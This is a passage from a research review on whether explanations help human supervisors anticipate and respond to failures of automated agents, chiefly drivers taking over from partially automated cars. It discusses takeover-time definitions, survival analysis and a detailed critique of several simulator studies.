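Narayan also sorted participants by how they reasoned. Those who mostly weighed the robot's costs and rewards generally predicted better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. This fits the idea that a useful mental model includes the trade-offs behind an action. The comparison is weak, though, because fifteen people reasoned mainly about costs and rewards and only one to four used each of the other styles. People who are good at such puzzles may also be more likely to think about costs and rewards.

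### Predicting that the agent is wrong

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, studied a task closer to the driver's problem. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a seven-by-seven-block city. At each junction, an assistant suggested a direction and gave a reason, and the participant decided which way to go. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. A wrong turn could lead to a roadblock, so participants had to judge each suggestion before they saw its result.

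The reason given for each suggestion indicated whether the suggestion was wrong. A good reason mentioned the shortest route or an obstacle such as a construction site, while a bad one mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio. For example, the assistant might suggest a left turn because the president's motorcade was in town. Silva and colleagues told participants this rule beforehand and listed most of the irrelevant topics.

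In the first study, 30 people used three explanation formats in turn: a sentence, a picture with the important parts highlighted, and a decision tree, which is a chart of yes/no questions leading to the suggestion. People accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with highlighted pictures. Decision trees took longer to read, but people using them were less likely to make several mistakes in a row. Sentences were the most popular format, but people did not always perform best with the format they preferred.

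This result shows that the form of an explanation affects how well people can use it to reject bad advice. But every participant had an explanation at every junction, so the study did not measure how much explanations help compared with having none. Participants also had a small map showing the car's position and the goal, and may have used it to reject some suggestions. A comparison group with the map and the suggestions but no explanations would have shown how much the explanations added.

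The rule also made the task much easier than a driver's. An irrelevant reason always meant a wrong suggestion, so anyone who applied the rule perfectly would have caught every wrong suggestion without a false alarm. The driver in the Motional tests and the participants in Srivastava and colleagues' Mars landing had to discover the warning signs themselves.

Silva and colleagues wrote the reasons by hand, and their assistant was a route-finding program rather than a learned controller. The program computed the best direction, and the researchers reversed it when they wanted a wrong suggestion. The irrelevant reason therefore did not contribute to the mistake. A real system can give a sensible reason for a bad decision, and someone following the rule would accept that decision.

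Some participants did not use the rule even in this simple setting. The first study had only six different sentences, and a few people said it was easier to memorise the correct explanations than to look for irrelevant reasons. Silva and colleagues then increased the number of sentences to 47 and made the other formats more varied too. None of the 12 people who tried the new versions could memorise the correct explanations. Any test that repeats its explanations has this problem, because people can learn which ones go with failures without considering what they mean.

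Other participants knew a suggestion was wrong and followed it anyway. This tended to happen when the suggested turn pointed towards the goal, and some hoped that "this time it will be right". The main score was the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, so it counts these participants as having missed the mistake. It would have been better to ask people whether each suggestion was right before they chose a direction. The score also leaves out false alarms, where people reject a correct suggestion. The researchers' count of participants' mistakes combines false alarms with missed errors, so neither measure alone shows how well a person can tell wrong suggestions from right ones.

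Participants faced little time pressure. Silva and colleagues measured how long people considered each explanation, which suggests that people could take as long as they needed.

A second study, with 60 people, tried to choose the best format for each person at each junction. A neural network predicted which way the person would turn, and the assistant then picked a format at random from a weighted mixture:

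d_B = λ d_P + (1 − λ) d_T

Here d_P gives more weight to formats the person likes, and d_T to formats with which the person has made fewer mistakes. The assistant favoured formats the person liked when the network confidently predicted a correct turn (high λ), and the format that had worked best when the network confidently predicted a wrong turn (low λ).

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with this method than when the assistant chose formats at random or followed only their preferences. There was no significant difference between this method and sentences alone, but only 12 people took part in that comparison. The method would also be hard to use in a car, because the assistant needs the right direction to determine whether a person is about to make a mistake, and a car that had this information could take the right action itself. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that this information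 may be hard to get outside the laboratory.

### Why predicting usual actions may not help with rare failures

Predicting an agent's usual actions is easier to test than predicting its failures, because every moment of ordinary driving supplies a case, while failures are scarce. But people can get better on average at predicting the usual actions while getting worse at predicting the rare failures.

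Suppose that 5% of the cases in a test are unusual and that all the failures are among them. Without an explanation, people correctly predict the agent's action in 80% of the usual cases and 30% of the unusual ones. An explanation that makes the usual pattern clearer raises the first figure to 90%, but the second falls to 10% because people now rely more on the pattern. Overall accuracy rises from 77.5% to 86%, so the experiment would show a clear benefit, even though people predicted the action correctly only a third as often in the unusual cases.

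These numbers are invented, but Anderson and colleagues found part of this pattern. Their participants predicted some decisions well and others worse than chance. A simple rule helped people without explanations at some points, but it would have led them to wrong predictions at others. The agent generally played well, so its surprising choices in that game were not failures. Failures are likely to be at least as hard to predict, because people tend to assume that a competent system will do something sensible.

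A person can also predict an action correctly and still miss the failure behind it. For example, a driver may correctly expect the car to brake late for a cyclist but not realise that its planner is at fault. Even if an explanation tells her what the car will do, it may not help her predict what a pedestrian will do.

People can also foresee a failure without being able to predict what the system will do. A driver who knows that the car's cameras work badly in heavy rain may rightly expect a failure without knowing whether the car will brake unnecessarily or drift out of its lane. Participants in the city experiment could reject a suggestion because of the reason given for it, without being able to predict what the assistant would suggest at the next junction. An experiment that tested only action prediction would not measure either ability.

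The hardest failures to foresee may come from something that seems irrelevant. In the coffee experiment, the agent failed after the researchers removed an object that the recipe did not need but the agent had come to depend on. Hardly anyone without the pictures could explain the failure, and even with them, only about a quarter of people found the cause after seeing it happen. Someone who had watched the agent make coffee successfully a hundred times and could predict every step would have had no reason to suspect this dependence. Similarly, the driving policies in Jeon and colleagues' simulations left the road more often when there was no other traffic.

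Researchers could turn the diagnosis experiments into tests of failure prediction with little new material. Before the coffee-making agent moves, they could show people the altered scene and a picture of the agent's training surroundings, then ask whether it will finish the recipe. Some scenes would need changes that don't affect the agent, or people could score well by predicting failure whenever they saw a difference. For the motorway agent, researchers could stop each recording five actions before a crash and mix these clips with clips of equally busy traffic in which no crash follows. People who had studied earlier crashes, either with or without explanations, would then predict which clips lead to a crash.

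## How to measure whether people respond in time

In most of the laboratory experiments, people had minutes to answer or no time limit, but a driver has a deadline. To find out whether she meets it, a researcher has to time six events on the same clock: a sign of the failure appears, she looks at it, she judges that she must act, she moves her hand or foot, control passes from the automation to her, and the harm occurs unless she has done enough to prevent it.

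### How much time a driver has

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards an obstacle 50 metres ahead, and its planner is not going to stop. The car would hit the obstacle in 3.6 seconds, but the driver has to act well before then, because even hard braking at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres to stop the car. For a distance d, a speed v and a deceleration a, the time before braking must begin is

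t = d/v − v/(2a)

In this case she has 3.6 − 1.0, or about 2.6 seconds, before she must start braking. If a display shows the problem after 1 second and she takes 1 second to read it, she has about 0.6 seconds to decide what to do and move her foot to the brake. The formula also assumes that the brakes work at full strength immediately. If they take 0.4 seconds to build up, she loses roughly another 0.2 seconds. If she starts braking half a second too late, she hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h.

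The time budget runs from the first usable sign of a failure to the last moment when action can prevent harm. It is 2.6 seconds for a driver who can tell from the start that the car will not stop, and 1.6 seconds for one who can learn this only from the display. Many researchers instead count up to the collision. *PADA-AD Test*, which describes a standardised takeover test, does this for its budgets of 8 and 5.5 seconds. Such a budget includes a final period when braking can no longer prevent a crash. For a stationary obstacle and the same hard braking, that period lasts 1 second at 50 km/h and 2 seconds at 100 km/h, so drivers with the same stated budget can have different amounts of time to act.

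When a system asks the driver to take over, its designers can choose how much time the driver has to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers often use 7 seconds. It proposes predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. In a silent failure, where the system gives no warning, nobody chooses this time, and even an announced failure may leave very little of it. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that made them drift out of their lane. The cars requested a takeover 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane, while drivers in earlier research took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request.

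### Same name, different clock

Researchers use the same terms for different stretches of time. *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (2014) defines reaction time as the time from when a person detects something to when they start to respond, and response time as the time from detection to when the response is complete. But researchers can't easily observe the moment of detection, so many start timing when the signal appears.

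The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure until the driver puts her hands on the wheel or presses a button. Others measure until her first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. A higher steering threshold gives a longer takeover time when the driver turns the wheel gradually. Wang and colleagues required 10 degrees in their silent-failure experiment.

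Definitions of lead time vary even more. Wang and colleagues apparently measure it from the takeover to the collision. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) measure it from the driver's first braking or steering to the moment the automation switches off.

In an invented example, the takeover request comes at 0 seconds, the driver's hands reach the wheel at 1.3 seconds, and she brakes at 2.4 seconds. The automation switches off at 2.5 seconds, and the collision would have happened at 6.0 seconds.

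| Term | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time, first reading of the standard | Request | Hands on wheel | 1.3 s |
| Takeover time, second reading | Request | First deliberate input | 2.4 s |
| Takeover time in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* | Takeover | Collision | 3.6 s |
| Lead time, Wang and Zhou | First braking or steering | Automation off | 0.1 s |
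| Lead time, Wang and colleagues | Takeover | Collision | 3.6 s |

A short takeover time is good in the first two rows and bad in the third. Someone comparing averages from these studies without checking the definitions could conclude that slower drivers were safer, or the reverse. Recording each event separately is better, as *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) does for the button press, the return of the driver's gaze to the road and the conscious takeover.

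It is harder to decide when to start timing a response if there is no request. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that real traffic conflicts often have no clear starting event, and describes a proposal to start timing when the first surprising evidence appears. But an explanation may change what a driver expects, and therefore what surprises her. If researchers time one group from a warning sign on the display and another from the car's first visible error, the response times are not comparable. They can avoid this by measuring how long before the potential collision each driver responds, because the collision would come at the same moment for both groups. On a real road, though, they need a simulated replay to estimate that moment.

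### Acting before the error is visible

A driver can avoid a crash by reacting quickly or by anticipating the car's mistake. One driver sees the car fail to slow for a cyclist and brakes 0.7 seconds later. Another already knows that the planner gives cyclists no weight, so she slows down before the car has done anything wrong. Her reaction time is not meaningful, but a researcher who records it as negative and deletes it as an error would lose the best evidence that she foresaw the failure.

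*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* includes an example from interviews with drivers. A driver using Tesla's Full Self-Driving was waiting to turn right while a woman waited to cross, and thought, "My car's gonna try to hit her." When the light changed, the car turned towards her. The driver described this afterwards, and hindsight can make a vague worry seem like a firm prediction. Stronger evidence would be a prediction recorded at the time, or a recording that showed the driver's foot already over the brake when the car turned.

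People who anticipate a mistake can also respond more gently. In the worked example, a driver who starts braking at 2.6 seconds must brake at the full 7 m/s². If she starts at 1 second, 2.7 m/s² is enough, which gives the traffic behind her more time to react.

Supervising automation seems to make people less likely to act early. In a driving-simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most people driving manually responded to hazards proactively. In hands-off Level 2 driving, drivers' first relevant manoeuvre came later and closer to a collision.

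Drivers can also look at a hazard and still fail to respond in time. In the test-track experiments of *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes before the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed with their eyes on the object. They evidently saw it but expected the car to deal with it, so faster reflexes would not have helped them. Measuring only where drivers looked would have classed these 21 as attentive.

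A slow response can also be a sensible choice. Drivers who are far from a traffic light when it turns yellow take longer to brake, probably because they know they can wait. Researchers therefore need to know how much time drivers had as well as how long they took to brake.

### Silent steering failures

Mole and colleagues took this into account by measuring how much time remained when the driver took over. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised an automated car in a simulator as it followed a bend at about 18 mph. A few seconds into each 15-second trial, the researchers added a constant error to the car's steering without any alert, and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

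The researchers varied how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody acted, from 2.2 to 19.5 seconds. Each person completed 192 trials. In half of them, they also listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button when they heard certain ones and kept count.

The measure was the time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to reach the edge of the road on its present course. If F is this time when the failure begins and RT is the reaction time, the safety margin M at takeover is

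M = F − RT

Without the letter task, the average margin was close to 0.33 + 0.36F seconds. Applied to the four failures that the researchers repeated most often, this formula gives:

| Time to road edge at failure | Average reaction time | Average margin at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

Drivers had the largest margins when they reacted most slowly, because they used only about 0.64 seconds of each extra second available and kept the other 0.36 as margin. A researcher who looked only at reaction times would have wrongly concluded that people coped worst with the mildest failures.

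The results are also evidence against assuming that each driver has a fixed reaction time, which can be subtracted from any time budget. Mole and colleagues suggest that people may respond once they have accumulated enough evidence of an error, so that a small error over a long time has the same effect as a large error over a short time. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of models based on this idea, reports that a model with a fixed reaction time started braking later than human drivers in real near-misses.

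The letter task made drivers act later, reducing the average margin by about 0.1 seconds, and probably made their response times more variable. It also reduced their initial steering correction by about 12% for the same remaining margin. These average effects are small, but they matter most when the margin is already short. A spoken explanation also requires listening and might have similar effects, although the experiment didn't test one.

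About 61% of the variation in margins came from differences between trials by the same person, and about 35% came from differences between people. Selecting quick drivers would therefore remove only part of the risk.

In the experiment, drivers always took over before the car left the road, though on nine occasions it left the road afterwards. Mole and colleagues then used their model to predict what a wider range of drivers would do, counting any takeover with less than 0.5 seconds remaining as a lane exit. For a failure that would take the car off the road in 2 seconds, they predicted lane exits in 1.3% of cases without the letter task and 4.4% with it.

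Mole and colleagues regard these figures as a best case. Their participants knew that failures would come, had many chances to practise, and faced no traffic and few visual distractions. Earlier research on takeover requests suggests that people respond about a second later when they don't expect a request. When the researchers added a second's delay to their model, more than three-quarters of failures on a typical rural bend and a typical motorway bend ended in a lane exit. This estimate is rough because it adds the same second to every response, whereas drivers in their experiment reacted faster to more severe failures. But it shows how much the prediction depends on whether drivers are surprised, and it is hard to keep surprising people over 192 trials.

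### Late responses and missing ones

The average response time can be shorter than the time budget even when many people respond too late. Takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that a few people take much longer than the rest. Suppose the times follow a log-normal curve, a common model for skewed data, with a median of 2.0 seconds and a mean of 2.3 seconds. If the budget is 2.6 seconds, the mean is within it, but about three in ten drivers respond too late.

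Averages are even more misleading when some people never respond. Suppose that 100 drivers without a display face a failure and have 4 seconds to brake. Eighty brake in time, after 2.0 seconds on average, and 20 never brake. With a display, the same 80 respond as before, and 15 of the other 20 brake after 3.4 seconds. The display has cut the share who fail to brake in time from 20% to 5%, but it appears to slow people down because the average among those who brake rises from 2.0 to 2.2 seconds.

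Survival analysis keeps the people who don't respond in the calculation. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients survive, and here "survival" means that a driver has not yet responded. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of drivers who have still not responded at time t:

S(t) = Π(1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), multiplied over all response times up to t

Here dᵢ is the number who respond at a given moment, and nᵢ is the number still under observation who had not responded before it. Suppose three of ten drivers brake at 1.5 seconds, which leaves 70% who have not yet braked. The recording of one of the others cuts out at 2.0 seconds, so he counts only up to that point. At 2.5 seconds, two of the remaining six brake, and the estimate falls to 0.7 × 4/6, or 47%.

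The method assumes that people who drop out of observation would have responded like those who remain. This is reasonable when a camera breaks, but not when a driver crashes. A driver who hits the obstacle at 2.0 seconds can no longer respond in time, and should count as a non-responder for the rest of the curve.

A missing response can mean that the trial ended too soon or that the driver failed to act in time. Mole and colleagues observed no takeover in 14.4% of the trials they analysed, because the trial ended first. In those trials the car was drifting gradually and was still on the road, so they modelled the response as one that might have come later. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, drivers did not take over in 32 of 218 recorded trials, and all 32 ended in a collision, so leaving them out would have removed the worst outcomes.

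*Effects of driver compensatory behaviour on risks of critical pedestrian collisions* applies the method to manual driving with simulated gaps in the driver's field of view. Everyone braked when their vision was normal, but in one of the two impaired conditions, drivers did not brake in an estimated 13% of events. An average braking time would not have shown this.

Readers also need to check which event the analysis counts. In most survival analyses of takeovers, the event is the response, so a higher event rate means faster responses. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) instead classed any reaction slower than 3.55 seconds as an unsafe event. Under this cutoff, a 3.6-second reaction is classed with a 10-second one rather than with a 3.5-second one.

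### Whether the response was good enough

A driver can take over quickly and still not regain control. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people supervised a simulated car that reached its limits in a bend. Their steering reaction times were between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, but all of them entered the oncoming lane. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, recorded 15 drivers who had to steer round an obstacle after a request to take over. The drivers hardly steered in the first second, overcorrected until about 6 seconds, and then steered steadily.

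An experiment's design can make this period impossible to study. Wang and colleagues paused their simulator as soon as a driver took over during a failure, then skipped the rest of the event as if the driver had avoided the hazard. A light press on the brake just before impact would therefore have counted as a success.

The most common measure of safety after a takeover is the minimum time to collision (TTC). TTC is the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Wang and Zhou measured it in recordings of real-road takeovers by drivers using a range of Level 2 systems. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum TTC was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before.

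Most of these drivers may still have responded well, because TTC can keep falling after a driver starts braking hard enough to avoid a crash. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so that TTC is 3 seconds. The driver brakes enough to reduce the closing speed by 2 m/s every second. TTC keeps falling for 2.8 seconds, to about 2.2 seconds, before it starts to rise. At that constant rate of braking, the cars stop closing with 5 metres to spare. The 78.5% figure does show that the danger often peaks after the driver has taken over, so a measurement at the moment of takeover would miss the peak.

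A driver can also keep a high minimum TTC and still respond poorly. Liang and colleagues note in their review that drivers often achieve a high minimum by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable. Researchers therefore also record the strongest deceleration and the largest steering movement. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, shorter time budgets produced faster reactions but also harsher control of the car. Braking at 7 m/s² is correct for a driver with no time to spare but excessive for one who could have stopped at 2.7 m/s², so a useful measure is the difference between the driver's actual deceleration and the deceleration the situation required.

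Sometimes the right response is to accelerate rather than brake or steer. In a second scenario in the study of 32 drivers, the car braked for no reason, and the driver could override it by pressing the accelerator. Twenty-five failed to do so, although half of all the participants had received the kind of information found in a car's manual. A test that recorded only braking and steering could not have counted any correct responses.

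Finally, researchers have to count unnecessary takeovers, just as they have to count false alarms when they test prediction. This is hard to do with real-road recordings, because people switch off the automation for many ordinary reasons. Wang and Zhou started with 16,446 takeovers and kept 6,206, after excluding those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and those in which the reason was unclear. Estimating whether each remaining takeover was necessary would still require a simulated replay.

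Even with scripted failures in a simulator, researchers have to decide how early a driver can take over and still be counted as responding to the failure. Wang and colleagues classed any takeover outside a window of about ten seconds before the collision as an error. This works well for drivers who react to a hazard they can see. But someone who has learned that the car ignores pedestrians, and takes over 12 seconds early on a busy street, would get the same score as someone who panicked at a shadow. Asking drivers why they took over, before they learn what would have happened, would help distinguish these cases.

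## Whether explanations improve drivers' takeovers

Most experiments on explanations and takeovers start with an alert, so they measure how quickly or smoothly drivers respond, not whether drivers anticipate the failure. Few researchers have left the alert out. The most complete attempt is the 2026 simulator study by Wang and colleagues, in which the system failed without an alert and drivers saw boxes around the detected objects, a line showing the planned path, both, or neither.

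### Forty-eight drivers, six silent failures each

The drivers were 23 to 42 years old and already knew driver-assistance systems. Each used one display, either by day or by night, so each display had 12 drivers, only six of whom drove in the dark. They practised on one silent failure and then met six more in a single drive. In three of these, the hazard, such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light, was in plain view. In the other three, something at the roadside hid the hazard at first.

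In the study, an experimenter rather than a learned controller drove the route in the CARLA simulator, and software replayed the recording with boxes and lines drawn over it. For each failure, the researchers left out the hazard's box, drew the path through the hazard, or did both. They chose where boxes would be missing, so drivers didn't have to deal with flickering boxes or errors by the explanation method itself.

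After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust in the car and how safe they had felt. Showing only the boxes raised rated awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display, on a scale with a maximum of 7. Adding the planned path to the boxes lowered the rating by 0.45 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the combined display showed too much at once.

Showing the planned path raised trust instead, by about 16 points on its own and 21 points together with the boxes. Individual ratings ranged from 0 to 91. Drivers gave these ratings just after a failure, when the path on the display may have run straight through a pedestrian. Raising trust in a car that is failing may not make anyone safer. Drivers may have liked seeing the car's plans without checking whether the plans were good.

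Display type had no significant effect on whether drivers took over (p = 0.2), and it was dropped from the statistical model of how early they did so. Lighting and the visibility of the hazard mattered far more. With other factors held equal, the odds of a takeover at night were about one-fifteenth of the odds during the day, equivalent to a drop from a 95% to a 56% chance. Drivers also took over 0.6 seconds later at night, and 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view.

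Despite the result of p = 0.2, the experiment could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit from the displays. The researchers calculated that it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of display type.

Most takeovers came late. The hazard, or a clue to it, was in view for 8 to 15 seconds, but on average drivers took over only 1.1 seconds before the collision. At 30 km/h, hard braking must begin about 0.6 seconds before impact to prevent a crash. The takeover times had a standard deviation of almost a second, so some of the takeovers counted as successes probably came too late. The short average also suggests that most drivers were reacting to the hazard in front of them rather than using the display to anticipate a failure.

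### Did situation awareness carry a benefit?

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by raising situation awareness, which in turn led to more takeovers. They tested this with a path analysis. It estimates how much a display changes awareness (a), how strongly awareness goes with takeovers among people with the same display (b), and how much effect of the display remains once awareness is accounted for (c′). The effect through awareness is a × b, and the total effect is

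total = ab + c′

For the boxes, a was 0.84 and b was 0.51, so the effect through awareness (a × b) was 0.43. All three displays had a significant effect through awareness, and none had a significant direct effect. The researchers call this pattern consistent with full mediation, in which awareness accounts for the whole benefit.

They do not report the totals, but these follow from their estimates:

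| Display | Effect through awareness (ab) | Direct effect (c′) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

The units are standard deviations on a normal curve, as with d′. If 80% of drivers take over without a display, these totals imply that about 90% would with the boxes, 80% with the planned path and 85% with both. In this analysis, the planned path therefore has no overall benefit, despite its significant indirect benefit.

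This result could arise if the outcome affected drivers' awareness ratings, rather than awareness affecting the outcome. Drivers filled in the questionnaire after they had taken over or failed to. A driver who has just hit a pedestrian is likely to conclude that she wasn't very aware of him. Ratings would then correlate with takeovers (a positive *b*) even if awareness had no effect on whether drivers took over. A display full of information may also make drivers feel better informed, whether or not they use it (a positive *a*). Multiplying *a* and *b* would then give a positive effect "through awareness" even if the display changed nobody's behaviour.

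If that had happened, the direct effect would have to be negative and about as large as the indirect one, cancelling it out. The estimates for the planned path fit this pattern, with an indirect effect of 0.33 and a direct effect of −0.34. The estimates for the boxes don't, and they fit the researchers' account better. But the direct effects are too uncertain for either comparison to be strong evidence. For the boxes, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.68 to 0.70, which is compatible with a direct effect that lowers takeovers from 80% to 56% or raises them to 94%. With data this imprecise, not finding a direct effect isn't evidence that there is none.

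The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence the ratings. Even if they had asked for the ratings earlier, the link between awareness and takeovers could come from differences between drivers, because the researchers could randomly assign displays but not awareness. A driver who was rested, or good at watching roads, would tend to be more aware and also more likely to take over.

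The two analyses are also inconsistent. In the simpler regressions, only the boxes raised awareness significantly above the level without a display, while in the path analysis all three displays did. The relation between awareness and takeovers differed between displays in the regressions (p = 0.03), but the path analysis uses a single value of b for all of them.

A separate study gives reason to doubt that people who feel more aware of a driving situation are more aware of it. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment with 225 people that compared eight ways of adding information to a takeover request with a request that added none. The added information raised subjective ratings but did not improve objective situation awareness. The displays accompanied an alert and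 used abstract information, so the result may not carry over to boxes drawn on the road, but relying on ratings alone would be misleading wherever such a gap exists.

A better test would be to stop the simulator before the outcome of some events, ask drivers where the pedestrian is and what the car is about to do, and check their answers. If drivers with boxes answered more accurately, and drivers who answered accurately took over more often, the indirect route would be much more believable, although differences between people could still explain part of this pattern.

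### Seventy missing events

Forty-eight drivers with six failures each should produce 288 events, but the summary of results covers 218. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the other 70, almost a quarter of the total, are missing. The sensors on the drivers' bodies may have made faulty recordings, in which case leaving those events out would probably do little harm to the results. The omissions would be more serious if they were events in which drivers had acted unusually early or not at all.

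The 70 missing events could change the results considerably. Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the other 218. If they took over in all 70 missing events, the overall share of missed takeovers would be 11%. If they took over in none, it would be 35%. The researchers also don't break the 32 down by display, so it is unclear how many collisions happened with boxes and how many without.

It is also unclear how many events the statistical tests included. Several tests list 238 or 239 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities the model estimates. A model of 218 events cannot have that many, whereas 288 events from 48 drivers would leave about 240. Either the models included events that are missing from the summary, or one set of numbers is wrong.

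The researchers also do not report how many unnecessary takeovers drivers made, meaning those outside the window around a failure, or whether the number differed between displays. Without that count, we cannot rule out that extra takeovers during failures reflect suspicion alone. Drivers had good reason to be wary, since they met a failure every few minutes and an unnecessary takeover had almost no consequences because the drive resumed afterward.

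The paper contradicts itself about night driving. In the results table and the text beside it, drivers rated their awareness 0.25 points lower at night than by day. But the discussion and conclusion state that awareness was higher at night, and on that basis propose a "night-time vigilance effect" in which distrust makes drivers more watchful. The table is more believable because it gives an estimate with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Drivers also took over much less often and later at night, which fits lower awareness better than higher.

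### Signs of readiness in the brain and muscles

One measurement does support the vigilance account. The odds of muscle activity during a failure were about four times higher at night. Drivers wore sensors on a forearm and the right calf, along with 32 scalp electrodes. Such measurements could in principle reveal anticipation that doesn't show in pedal use. If a driver's leg tenses before the car makes a mistake, she may already be responding to a failure she foresees.

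Drivers' muscles became active in 190 of the 218 events, and drivers took over in 186. On average, the first muscle activity came 3.3 seconds before the end of the event. If the researchers measured takeover lead time from the same moment, drivers got ready about two seconds before they acted. However, the threshold for activity was only 10% of the normalised signal, which a driver might reach by shifting in the seat. The researchers also do not compare failures with uneventful stretches of the drive, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

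In the brain recordings, drivers who rated their awareness higher showed weaker alpha rhythms over the parietal region, towards the back of the head. Earlier research links a drop in these rhythms to visual attention. The relation was weak, and the model that included it explained about 5% of the variation. According to the paper's text, the alpha response also came earlier in more aware drivers, but the coefficient in the table is positive, at 0.43 seconds per point of awareness. That would mean a later response if the researchers timed it from the start of the event.

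These findings do not show that any display made drivers ready sooner. Display type had a borderline effect on the timing of muscle activity (p = 0.048), but no two displays differed significantly, and the researchers describe these tests as exploratory. They also tested a model in which the display affects awareness, which in turn affects brain activity, but rejected it because no version fitted the data acceptably.

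### Planned paths on the windshield

Showing drivers the car's planned path had better results in other experiments. *Walking the Line*, from Kyung Hun Jung's laboratory at Kennesaw State University, proposes that drivers who see this path projected on the road may notice a coming crash without a takeover request. Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, tested such a projection in silent failures, where the car gives no warning. According to Wang and colleagues, the projection improved drivers' takeovers.

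*Is my AV crashing?* (2023) asked people in an online experiment to anticipate silent failures from photographs. They anticipated failures with 87% accuracy when the car's intended path was drawn on the photograph, while boxes around objects had no significant effect. The experiment tested anticipation directly, because people judged what was about to happen without having to operate a car. But the 87% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the photographs showed failures, and each photograph showed a fixed path that a real planner would keep revising.

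These results seem to conflict with the newer simulator study, in which the boxes looked more useful than the path. The difference may be due to chance, given 12 drivers per display. The type of hazard may also contribute. Wang and colleagues criticise the earlier windshield experiments for using relatively simple scenarios, and a path that crosses a single visible obstacle is easy to read. Neither display indicates a pedestrian who is still behind a parked car, which may partly explain why hidden hazards were so much harder for everyone.

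### Explaining a takeover that the car has announced

Once the car has issued a takeover request, an explanation can do less. It might help the driver find the hazard or choose what to do, but listening to it uses up some of the time she has to respond.

In a much-cited experiment, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a simulated car that braked automatically for sudden obstacles. The students were already driving, so the experiment did not involve takeovers. About a second before the car braked, one group heard a spoken "how" message ("Car is braking"), another a "why" message ("Obstacle ahead"), a third both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and the fourth no message.

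Students who heard only that the car was braking strayed over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who also heard why. Among students who were not told that the car was braking, hearing the reason made no difference. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave responsibility to the car and neglect even the steering, which was still their job. Students who heard both messages steered best but also had the most negative feelings.

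This evidence is modest. The researchers measured six aspects of driving, including collisions and speeding, and found a significant difference in only one. Its test statistic corresponds to p = 0.011, which would not be significant after the simplest correction for testing six measures. More importantly, the automatic braking always worked, so nobody had to foresee a mistake or take control from the car. The experiment therefore shows at most that the wording of a message can affect how people steer.

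In *Why do I have to drive now?* (Körber and colleagues, 2018), 40 people in a driving simulator responded to three takeover requests, some with more obvious causes than others. Half of the participants received an explanation, but only after the takeover was over. The experiment examined participants' trust in the automation and acceptance of it. An explanation given after a takeover cannot make that takeover faster. It might help a driver anticipate the next failure, but ratings of trust and acceptance cannot show whether it does.

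Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, varied both the timing and the content of what drivers heard. In their simulator, 23 people played a number game on a tablet until the car handed over control near a construction zone. Each person experienced four versions of the handover:

- a beep 15 seconds before the critical point
- a general spoken notice 30 seconds before it, followed by the beep
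- the beep, followed by a spoken explanation
- the spoken explanation at 30 seconds, followed by the beep

Thirteen people ranked the early explanation first, and nobody ranked the beep alone first. Average ranks across all participants, where 1 is best, were 1.7 for the early explanation, 1.9 for the early general notice, 2.8 for the late explanation and 3.6 for the beep alone. The difference between the early explanation and the early general notice was not significant. People apparently valued the extra 15 seconds, but the experiment provides no clear evidence that they gained much from learning the reason.

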